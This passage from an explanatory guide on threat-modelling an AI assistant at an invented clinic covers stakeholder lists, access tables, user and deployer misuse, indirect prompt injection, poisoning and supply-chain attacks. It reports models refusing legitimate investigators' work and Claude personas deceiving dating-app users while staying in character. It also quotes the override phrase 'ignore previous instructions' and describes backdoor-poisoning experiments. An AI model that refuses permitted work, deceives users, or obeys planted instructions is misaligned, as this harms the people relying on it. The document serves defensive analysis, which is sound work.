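| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Ten groups of people by task, from design to oversight; third-party suppliers and evaluators; end users; affected individuals and communities; the general public; bodies that offer guidance, such as trade associations | Cloud host, annotators, e-mail senders |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Provider, producer, customer, partner, subject, relevant authorities | Library maintainers, e-mail senders |
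| EU AI Act, operators | Provider, deployer, product manufacturer, authorised representative, importer, distributor | Cloud host, annotators, patients, relatives, e-mail senders |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users, affected entities | Cloud host, annotators, e-mail senders |

None of the four lists includes a role for an attacker, and neither does the list in NIST's misuse guideline, so the team still has to work out what harm each party could do.

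NIST's list covers people outside the organisation most broadly. It includes those whom a system affects indirectly, whether or not they use it, and it counts members of affected communities among the people who help with design. But it classes anyone outside who supplies data, models or related services as a "third-party entity", so a labelling firm and a cloud company could fall under the same heading. NIST's *Audience* (2023), the chapter that introduces these actors, now carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

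Several of the six roles in the ISO/IEC list have sub-roles, which make the list more useful. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, lists platform providers under providers, which could cover the cloud host. Partners include system integrators, data providers, evaluators and auditors, so the clinic's IT contractor has a place too. According to Holistic AI, an AI governance company, the standard's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone who can affect a decision or activity, or who is or feels affected by it. Someone who e-mails the clinic fits that definition, but none of the six roles describes a person whose only connection is that the assistant reads their words. ISO/IEC plans to publish an amendment on generative AI in March 2027, but the new definitions in its 2025 draft cover models and techniques, not parties.

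The AI Act's operators are the narrowest set. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) observes that the law relies on the provider and the deployer to look after the interests of end users and affected people. It also points to Article 27, which deals with assessing risks to affected people before a system goes into use. A deployer's legal paperwork can therefore mention a patient who is not one of the six operators.

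ETSI's most helpful addition is the data custodian, who controls permissions for data and is responsible for its integrity. A system can have several. One at the clinic looks after the patient records, and another at the AI company looks after the training data. ETSI mentions cloud operators only in a provision about contracts. Its definition of "affected entities" seems to contain a mistake, because it covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. NIST's definition uses the phrase "directly or indirectly affected", and the next sentence is almost identical in both documents. ETSI probably meant the same thing, and a team that uses its list should include people the system affects directly.

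The lists also use the same words for different parties. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) quotes the full definition. In ISO/IEC 22989, as URM Consulting summarises it, a producer designs and develops AI systems, and a provider supplies products or services that use AI. The AI company at the clinic is a provider under the Act, and both a producer and a provider under ISO/IEC 22989. The clinic's role can change too, since ETSI notes that a system operator can become a provider under the Act if it changes the system.

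An organisation with several roles under the AI Act must complete the questionnaire in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) once for each role. Treating roles separately works for legal duties, but in an access table it is safer to list all of an organisation's roles in one row. For example, if the AI company also made the booking tool, it could combine what patients write in the chat with when they see a doctor, and two separate rows would hide this.

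Two academic lists fill some of the gaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how 272 experts rank AI risks, lists seven actors, including infrastructure providers and affected stakeholders. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists infrastructure providers, data providers and intermediaries, such as firms that offer data-labelling tools, separately. It adds that data providers have considerable indirect influence on results, even when they have no involvement with the model itself.

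For the clinic, the ISO/IEC list with its sub-roles is probably the best one to start with, followed by NIST's for the people outside. The team would find the e-mail senders only by asking who can influence what the assistant reads, because neither list would lead to them.

### The clinic's access table

The table below lists the 15 parties at the invented clinic. A dash means the party has no access at that stage, and "could" marks something a party can do but has no legitimate reason to do.

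| Party | Training | Delivery | Set-up | Daily use | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authors of public web pages | Influence the model through pages it learns from | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Annotators | Read some chats; influence the model through labels and rankings | – | – | – | – |
| 3. AI company | Reads and changes data and weights | Changes the model version | Influences the set-up through default settings | Reads whatever the clinic sends to the model | Decides when a version ends and what to delete |
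| 4. Engineers at the AI company | Read and change the parts they work on | Change the updates they prepare | – | Read chats when they investigate faults | Could read copies that remain |
| 5. Cloud host | – | Could read or change the stored weights | – | Could read traffic; can stop the service | Could read backups |
| 6. Maintainers of software libraries | – | Change the code in the next update | – | Could read or change what passes through their code | – |
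| 7. Booking-tool maker | – | Changes the tool and its description | – | Reads bookings; influences the assistant through the tool's replies | Could read old bookings |
| 8. Clinic managers | Influence later versions by agreeing to share chats | – | Decide what the assistant may open and do | Read usage reports | Decide when to stop and what to delete |
| 9. IT contractor | – | Installs updates | Changes instructions, permissions and access keys | Reads logs | Closes accounts; could keep a working key |
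| 10. Receptionists | – | – | – | Read chats and e-mail; change bookings and draft replies | – |
| 11. Doctors and nurses | – | – | – | Read and change the records that the assistant reads | – |
| 12. Patients who use the chat | Influence later versions through shared chats | – | – | Read their own records; change their own bookings | – |
| 13. Patients' relatives | Influence later versions through shared chats | – | – | Read and change the bookings of the patient they help | – |
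| 14. E-mail senders | – | – | – | Influence the assistant through the inbox | – |
| 15. Patients who never use the assistant | – | – | – | No access, but the assistant can open their records | – |

A party with only one filled cell in its row can still do harm. An e-mail sender, for example, could steer the assistant and reach medical notes that a relative with a helper's login can't open. David C advises assuming that an attacker has the model's tools. The team should therefore note, beside every party who can influence the assistant, what the assistant's single account would let that party do.

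Relatives have their own row because the helper's login gives them access. A relative who picks up a patient's unlocked phone has the patient's access instead, and then belongs in row 12. The AI company and its engineers have separate rows because the company can change its policy on keeping chats, but an engineer acting alone can't. The company can also monitor its engineers, while the clinic can do little to monitor the company.

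The patients in row 15 have no access, so the team would never find them by asking who can read, change or influence something. It finds them by asking whose information the assistant can open. A patient who always telephones may never have heard of the assistant, but it could still leak their diagnosis.

Eleven of the 15 parties fit the four classes of attacker fairly well. Web authors and e-mail senders are external adversaries, and annotators and the AI company's engineers are insiders. The cloud host, library maintainers and booking-tool maker are supply-chain intermediaries. Receptionists, doctors and nurses, patients who chat and relatives are end users. The AI company, the clinic's managers and the patients who never use the assistant fit none of the classes. The IT contractor fits only loosely as an insider, because insiders in that scheme help develop the model and the contractor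 works on the clinic's settings.

The clinic has to guess at much of the first two columns because it has never seen the AI company's training process or met its annotators. The team should mark these cells as assumptions and ask the company to confirm them. ETSI's standard gives the team some support for this request. Under the standard, a system operator has to tell end-users how it will use and store their data and who will have access to it, including any retraining or review by employees or partners. An outside developer has to give the operator that information. Developers must also tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models.

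The clinic should fill in the retirement column before it signs the contract, because it will have less influence over its suppliers once it leaves them. ETSI requires an organisation that retires a system to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely and to involve the data custodians. The clinic therefore needs to agree who will delete the chats and old bookings, and who will cancel the contractor's keys.

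Fifteen rows are more than a small clinic can defend against equally, but it shouldn't cut or rank them until the list is complete.

### When to split a row and when to merge two

A common error is to merge parties whose access differs. A list for the clinic might put a receptionist, who can alter a draft e-mail, and a doctor, who can alter a medical record, under the single heading "staff". Having a second person check some outgoing messages could protect the clinic against a dishonest receptionist, but it would not protect against false notes in a record, which the assistant would repeat to the patient as fact.

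Published lists encourage this error because their groups are broad. ETSI's "end-users" include both employees and consumers, so the receptionist and the patient are in the same group. Its "system operators" include businesses that install AI for others under contract, so the clinic's managers share a role with the contractor who holds the keys. Foundjem and colleagues classify threats only as insider or outsider, so the booking-tool maker and somebody who sends one e-mail are both outsiders, even though, of the two, only the toolmaker can read the bookings.

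Teams can also err by adding job titles that bring no new access. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) gives seven example titles for the role of developer, among them data engineer, modeler, data scientist and software engineer. NIST names 14 kinds of people who may take part in design, including product managers, system funders and legal experts. Such lists help an organisation assign work, but copying them into an access table produces rows with identical cells. The team may spend time on those rows and still overlook the person who maintains a software library.

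A person needs a new row if they can read, change or influence anything that no existing row covers. A ward nurse, a senior nurse and a temporary doctor at the clinic all read and change the same records, so they share row 11 despite their different titles. A head receptionist who can also create staff accounts needs a new row, because that power would let them gain any other staff member's access. A job title can also hide the need for a new row. If the temporary doctor's login still works after the contract ends, the table should list a former employee with access to records.

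People who differ only in motive share a row. A receptionist who looks up an ex-partner's appointments and one who sells phone numbers to an insurer go in the same row, but each needs a separate entry in the threat model.

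## Users and deployers who misuse the system

The patients who chat with the clinic's assistant are the hardest people on the clinic's list to defend against, because the assistant was built for them. They already have logins, and the assistant is supposed to do what they ask. If the clinic blocks too many requests, the assistant becomes useless. In an earlier edition of the rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) singled out harmful instructions as a difficult case because helping the user conflicts directly with preventing harm.

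Patients who chat share one row in the access table, but the clinic needs several threat-model entries for them. Here are three, with the defences that suit each.

| What the patient does | Who pays | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a doctor and asks for a neighbour's test results | The neighbour | Letting the assistant open only the logged-in patient's record | Checking the medical accuracy of answers |
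| Asks for a letter in the clinic's style telling people to pay a bill into a new account | The strangers who receive it | Looking for repeated requests from one account, then closing it | Limiting access to records, because the letter needs none |
| Asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday, and believes a wrong answer | The patient | Testing the advice; passing urgent symptoms to a nurse | Looking for suspicious accounts, because the patient is honest |

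The defence against the first patient is the most dependable because, unlike the clinic's current set-up, it doesn't rely on the model detecting a lie. The letter is harder to stop because a clinic that changes banks might legitimately need one.

The third patient's mistake is accidental misuse. Microsoft notes that people may also assume safeguards exist where they don't. For example, a patient might think that a nurse reads every chat and report a worrying symptom there instead of telephoning. Microsoft's guide *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends signalling uncertainty and adding guardrails when a system supports high-impact decisions. A permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes is probably too weak, since it looks the same under right and wrong answers. The clinic could instead say beside the chat box that no nurse reads the messages, and give a telephone number.

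Staff can also rely too much on the assistant. If a doctor trusts its summary of a record and misses an allergy, the patient suffers for the doctor's mistake. Showing the original passage beside each line of the summary would make such errors easier to catch. Microsoft acknowledges that controls like these add development work, slow the system down and take up staff time.

### Whose instructions come first

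A model receives instructions from several parties, so the companies that train models set an order of authority among them. OpenAI sets its order in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. OpenAI's "developers" are the businesses that build products on its models, so most of them are deployers in the sense used here. If the clinic rented its model from OpenAI, the order would be OpenAI, the clinic, then the patient.

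The order applies to OpenAI's own rules too, since some are firmer than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because that breaks a hard rule, which neither users nor deployers can override. But the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override.

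thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October edition with the previous one and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The list of risks did change. It now separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or deployers, and puts the model's own failures under a third heading. That separation is useful for a threat model, because a user's instructions carry authority and a sentence in somebody's e-mail doesn't. The new edition also tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

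Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, has a similar order. The January 2026 version puts Anthropic first, then "operators" (deployers), then users, although it doesn't treat this as a strict hierarchy. thezvi describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

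The constitution lets a deployer restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them. For example, the clinic could tell Claude to discuss only appointments. Claude should still tell patients when it can't help, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information if a life is at risk. It also shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

The Model Spec protects users from deployers mainly through its hard rules. thezvi says these rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. The Spec's defaults probably protect users less, because a deployer ranks above its users and can change many of those defaults.

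### When the deployer is the attacker

A written rule may achieve little against a determined deployer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of dating apps that showed American users about three Claude-driven profiles for every real person. Users paid for extra messages, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The deployer instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, and gig workers handled the video calls.

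The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed in character, even though in some of these the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Catching this deployer required looking beyond individual conversations. The app stores had trouble too, because the apps contained a component that activated only during store review. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared details with Apple and Google.

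Deployers can also deceive users about which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Some requests contained sensitive material, including working passwords or keys from major Chinese companies. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and accuses it of copying Claude, so its account may be biased. But customers could not easily detect such rerouting, which is a good reason to include it in a threat model.

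Deployers usually write their own threat models, and few managers will list themselves as attackers. The clinic's managers could tell the assistant to steer patients towards paid appointments when free ones are available, or to discourage complaints. A patient representative would be better placed to write the entry on managers.

### Who the companies have caught

Anthropic's report covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* lists nine cases of alleged mass surveillance and six of conventional weapons development. Three of the weapons cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

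OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations, and one that OpenAI labels "virtual targeting".

The largest set of figures comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used the model to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may have contributed. Figures from different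 companies can't be added together, because some count accounts and others count networks or cases.

One of the state-linked cases Anthropic describes involves a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to set up phishing sites, run parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. To reach some targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described in July 2026.

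A criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Another broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The group also stole a target's keys for an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It was using the service under the victim's name, so an entry for "users" should cover anyone who holds the login or key, as well as the customer who signed up.

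Competitors can be hostile users too. A company may train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission, which is called unauthorised distillation. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have done this since February 2026, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have also warned about the practice.

Some people take part in an operation without knowing it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* covers an October 2026 OpenAI report on a fake research centre that targeted Latin America. Its local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith, while the operators used ChatGPT to produce internal and public material. A threat model that lists only people with malicious intent would omit those employees.

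### What the reports leave out

These reports show what people have tried, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. A company can report only what it detects on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its case studies aren't typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. OpenAI often withholds numbers, such as how many accounts were involved in the Latin American case.

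A company's known cases can give a distorted picture of who misuses its service if it catches some kinds of misuse more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service, of whom 100 write malware and 900 harass somebody they know. If the company catches half of the malware writers but only 1% of the harassers, it will have 50 malware cases and 9 harassment cases. Malware writers then make up about 85% of the known cases but only 10% of the people misusing the service.

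Some attackers are easier to catch for reasons unrelated to the harm they do. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so users there who connect through resellers are already breaking its rules, and its ordinary checks for fake accounts often catch them. A fraudster who is in a permitted country and uses a genuine credit card doesn't trigger those checks. A company also can't see what people do with models they download and run on their own computers.

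A company that detects misuse may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating apps, for instance, also used other companies' models to suggest replies for the gig workers and to create pictures. Attackers' own records can also mislead investigators. The operators in the Latin American case asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

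A deployer can use the reports to add kinds of attacker to its list, but it shouldn't remove an entry just because the reports don't mention it.

### Attackers at home and at work

A man who reads his partner's chats on a shared tablet doesn't need malware or a false account, so an AI company would find him very hard to detect. Researchers who study intimate partner abuse call someone like this a "UI-bound adversary", meaning that he is logged in and works through the ordinary user interface. He may know the password, own the tablet and pay for the subscription. He can also guess the answers to security questions, because he knows where his partner went to school.

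If an assistant has a memory, a man who gets into his partner's account doesn't have to scroll through months of chats. He can ask what "I" have said about moving out, and the assistant will probably treat him as the account's owner. He might also change the saved instructions so that the assistant gives his partner different advice later.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's new rules on context. If a user has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later wants an e-mail asking colleagues to change restaurants, the e-mail should mention only dietary restrictions. This keeps the pregnancy private from the colleagues, but it doesn't help when somebody else opens the account and asks about the pregnancy directly.

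Standard security advice may not help when the attacker is the user's partner. The partner may watch a long password being typed or have the phone that receives login codes, and a warning about a new login might go to an inbox they both read.

At the clinic, a controlling relative may already have a helper's login. It doesn't give access to medical records, but the name of an appointment could reveal that the patient is seeing a nurse about contraception or abuse. The clinic could use neutral names for appointments and let patients hide individual bookings. It should also offer to review a helper's access when the patient is alone. Suddenly cutting off access could alert an abuser and put the patient in danger, so the patient should decide whether and when to end it.

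A clinic receptionist who needs access to bookings can also use it to look up an ex-partner. The clinic can't take that access away, but it can record who opens each booking and have somebody check for lookups with no work reason. A manager who checks those records could misuse them too, for example by finding out which employee has asked the AI assistant about parental leave. The clinic should have a second person review the manager's own searches, and keep employees' private questions out of routine reports.

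### The cost of suspecting everyone

An AI company that treats every user as a possible attacker may read more of honest users' conversations and refuse more of their requests. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran into such refusals in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to *The Chain Left Home*, an EIN Presswire press release promoting a book on controlling AI agents, the company's investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the investigators' requests. They finished the work with a downloadable model on their own computers. An attacker could have done the same, so the refusals may have hindered the defenders more than they would have hindered an attacker.

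Monitoring also takes some privacy from people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot case describes the work of an engineer who had no way of knowing that Claude was processing it. Reading such material may still be necessary to uncover the rerouting.

Investigators may not know what a user intended even after reading the conversations, because knowledge that could support a biological weapon can also help somebody develop a vaccine. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports on five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support such weapons. Anthropic banned them, although it said it couldn't establish that they meant harm.

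A company can partly answer this objection by grading access instead of trusting or suspecting everyone. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic does this for cybersecurity. Its most capable models block requests for plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, while a verification programme lets defenders continue higher-risk work that attackers also do. In the biological cases, Anthropic used outright refusals, less capable models and closer monitoring.

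Some evidence suggests that stronger protection on the most capable model deters attackers. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cyber abilities of its Fable model and gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they judged the safeguards weaker. Grading safeguards by capability therefore protected Fable but moved some of the activity to other models. Verification also has a weakness, because giving verified accounts more access makes them more valuable to steal.

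The clinic can set access according to the request, without judging anyone's character. Anyone could ask about opening hours without logging in, and patients could log in to see their own bookings. If someone asks to send records to a new address, a receptionist could confirm the request with the patient first. The clinic could also delete most chats after a short time and let staff open a chat only for a stated reason, such as a complaint or repeated suspicious requests from the same account.

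## Outsiders who reach the system through content, data and components

The clinic's assistant takes in e-mails, training examples and software from people who have no login, so access rules that depend on a login don't cover them. To find these people, the team can go through everything the system reads, learns from or runs, trace each item back to the last party able to change it, and list that party. If that party passes items on without checking them, the team traces those items back another step.

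Here is the rule applied to five things that reach the clinic's assistant.

| What reaches the assistant | Last party able to change it | One step further back |
|---|---|---|
| An e-mail | The e-mail service | The sender, or the author of anything the sender forwards |
| A note on a booking | The booking-tool maker | The patient or relative who typed it |
| A medical record | The doctor or nurse who last edited it | The hospital whose letter they copied in |
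| A chat reused for training | The annotator who labels it | The patient who typed it |
| A free software library | The site that distributes it | The library's maintainers |

The booking note is easy to overlook. The assistant may read a relative's note while working for a receptionist, and the note could lead it to open records that the relative can't access with their own login.

For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI security company Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work and planted instructions in them as trial attacks. It used only places where any malicious actor could reasonably put an instruction and where text of any length would fit. An actor list has to be broader, because a short subject line can also carry an instruction, and a toolmaker can reach places that a stranger can't.

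### Content the system reads

Before 2023, researchers generally assumed that the person attacking a language model was the one typing to it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built. These attacks required less technical skill than most attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

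Injected instructions can reach an AI system by several routes, which add different people to the list. Someone can put them in a web page or social media post and wait for a search to bring it up. Someone else can e-mail them to an inbox that an assistant reads, or put them in public code that other programmers import. A website owner can trick users into copying text from the site and pasting it into the chat. The message then comes from the user's account, so a clinic that investigated it might suspect the wrong person. An assistant that both reads and sends e-mail could pass an injection on to the next inbox, in which case the apparent sender is an earlier victim.

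*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) examines who plants instructions for AI systems on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions, contributors of hosted material such as job advertisements 17.6%, and people commenting on forums, blogs or social media 1.8%.

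Many of these people were defending themselves. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues found about 4,100 instructions meant to protect personal information or copyright and about 3,100 meant to expose AI bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, while the largest group, about 8,500, was meant to make the AI system produce rubbish. A site operator who is tired of automated visitors could therefore disrupt the furniture shop's assistant without having anything against the shop. "Malicious website" would be a poor name for that entry.

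The search could find only wording close to known phrases on public pages, so it gives little idea of what people put in e-mails. Hostile use also appears to be growing. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google reports that malicious instructions in its scans of the public web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found one page with complete details of a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thinks templates shared across sites point to organised tools.

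### How often planted instructions succeed

Whether an outsider can manipulate an AI agent through the content it reads depends heavily on the model, the task and the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for places that an outsider might control, such as a product review, an advertisement or a comment in code. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

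The participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to cause, information that real outsiders usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn. However, even a low success rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, a 0.5% chance of success would become about 7% over 15 attempts, and 8.5% would become about 74%. Attackers can also copy one another. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and one participant contributed all the attacks of that type. An entry for "e-mail senders" should therefore include unskilled people who have found someone else's attack text.

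More recent models differ even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publicly records how models perform on safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that testers using attacks hidden in content compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Newer models aren't always safer. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, but the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

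The software around a model also affects how well it resists prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when a product feature scanned incoming content and blocked dangerous actions. Without the feature, the rate of successful attacks was 3.7%. A deployer that rents only the model can't assume it gets the same protection.

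Documents from business partners deserve separate attention because staff expect to rely on them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in industrial documents across tasks such as procurement, customs classification and chemical hazard labelling. The instructions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, most often when they tried to falsify the output. A dishonest supplier can do more harm by hiding an instruction in a document than by writing a false figure in it, because a person who opens the document may see the correct figure while the model reports a different one.

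The clinic should keep e-mail senders on its list no matter which model it rents. The results matter later, when the clinic decides how much protection each entry needs.

### Training data

Anyone whose writing a developer collects can influence the model. Earlier research made one person's influence among billions of pages seem negligible, because it assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that could mean more than 100,000 documents.

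Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

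The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a specific trigger. In this experiment, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it was no harder to poison. For that model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

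In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. This is particularly relevant to annotators and data vendors, since one contractor may write hundreds of examples in the course of normal work. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but add that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the public web.

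The study shows that a developer shouldn't leave small publishers off the list merely because they are small, but it doesn't show that somebody with 250 web pages can sabotage a commercial model. The researchers placed the documents in the training set themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them collected and past any filters. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and a more complicated behaviour than gibberish might need more examples. The team didn't test whether backdoors put in at the first stage of training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

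A developer tracing its data should list at least these parties:

- Authors and site operators, including volunteers who edit shared sites. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.
- Data vendors, who gather or buy text and can alter their copies after the authors have finished with them.
- Annotators and the firms that employ them.

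Data vendors need their own row because they can change thousands of authors' work at once, and checking the original web pages wouldn't reveal the changes. The clinic can't trace such changes itself, so it should ask the AI company who supplies the training data and who checks it.

### Components and the places that distribute them

A component is software, or sometimes a whole model, that the system runs but somebody else made. People who make components can often do more than people who write content. The writer of an e-mail has to get the model to act on it, but code in a library runs regardless of how the model would respond to it.

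The maker of a component can expose users to attack without intending any harm. In 2025, researchers at Koi Security found serious flaws in three extensions that Anthropic made to connect its Claude Desktop program to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The extensions ran with full permissions on the user's computer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. If an innocent question led Claude to read content that an attacker had prepared, the attacker's commands could run on that computer. Anthropic had fixed the flaws by the time Koi published its report.

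A team needs three entries in its threat model for an add-on: a maker who deliberately adds something harmful, an intruder who breaks into the maker's systems and alters the add-on, and a stranger who exploits a mistake the maker made unintentionally. Checking the maker's reputation helps mainly with the first, while restricting what the add-on can access helps with all three.

Someone other than the original developer may have changed a downloaded model before uploading it to a hub, by compressing it to run on cheaper computers or merging it with another model. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can appear harmless at full precision and behave differently once compressed, and that merging can spread a backdoor from one model to another. The list should name both the original developer and whoever made the copy that the system runs. It should also name the hub, which could deliver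 a different file from the one uploaded. Intruders can get into hubs too, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

### The Cathedral case

Attackers can also reach an AI company's secrets through software unrelated to AI. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's own researchers tried for several days without success, and its AI agents then got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that some of the messages concerned Anthropic's advanced models, and that Anthropic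 and many other companies use the software for sales and administration.

Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputes how serious it was. It says that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but didn't get source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic also says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thinks they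 reveal a gap in how Anthropic works with outside software suppliers.

Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But they agree on the route, which is the main thing a developer needs for an actor list. A diagram of how Anthropic trains and runs Claude would probably leave out the company's sales software, yet flaws in software of that kind exposed staff messages about its models. A developer should therefore trace any software that shares logins or data with the people who build the system.

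### Why teams miss these parties

Teams tend to list people from records they already have, such as user accounts, supplier contracts and the organisation chart. A stranger who e-mails the clinic isn't in any of these records. Neither is the volunteer who maintains a free library, because the clinic uses it without a contract. Annotators are missing too, because their contract is with the AI company or a labelling firm and the clinic never sees it.

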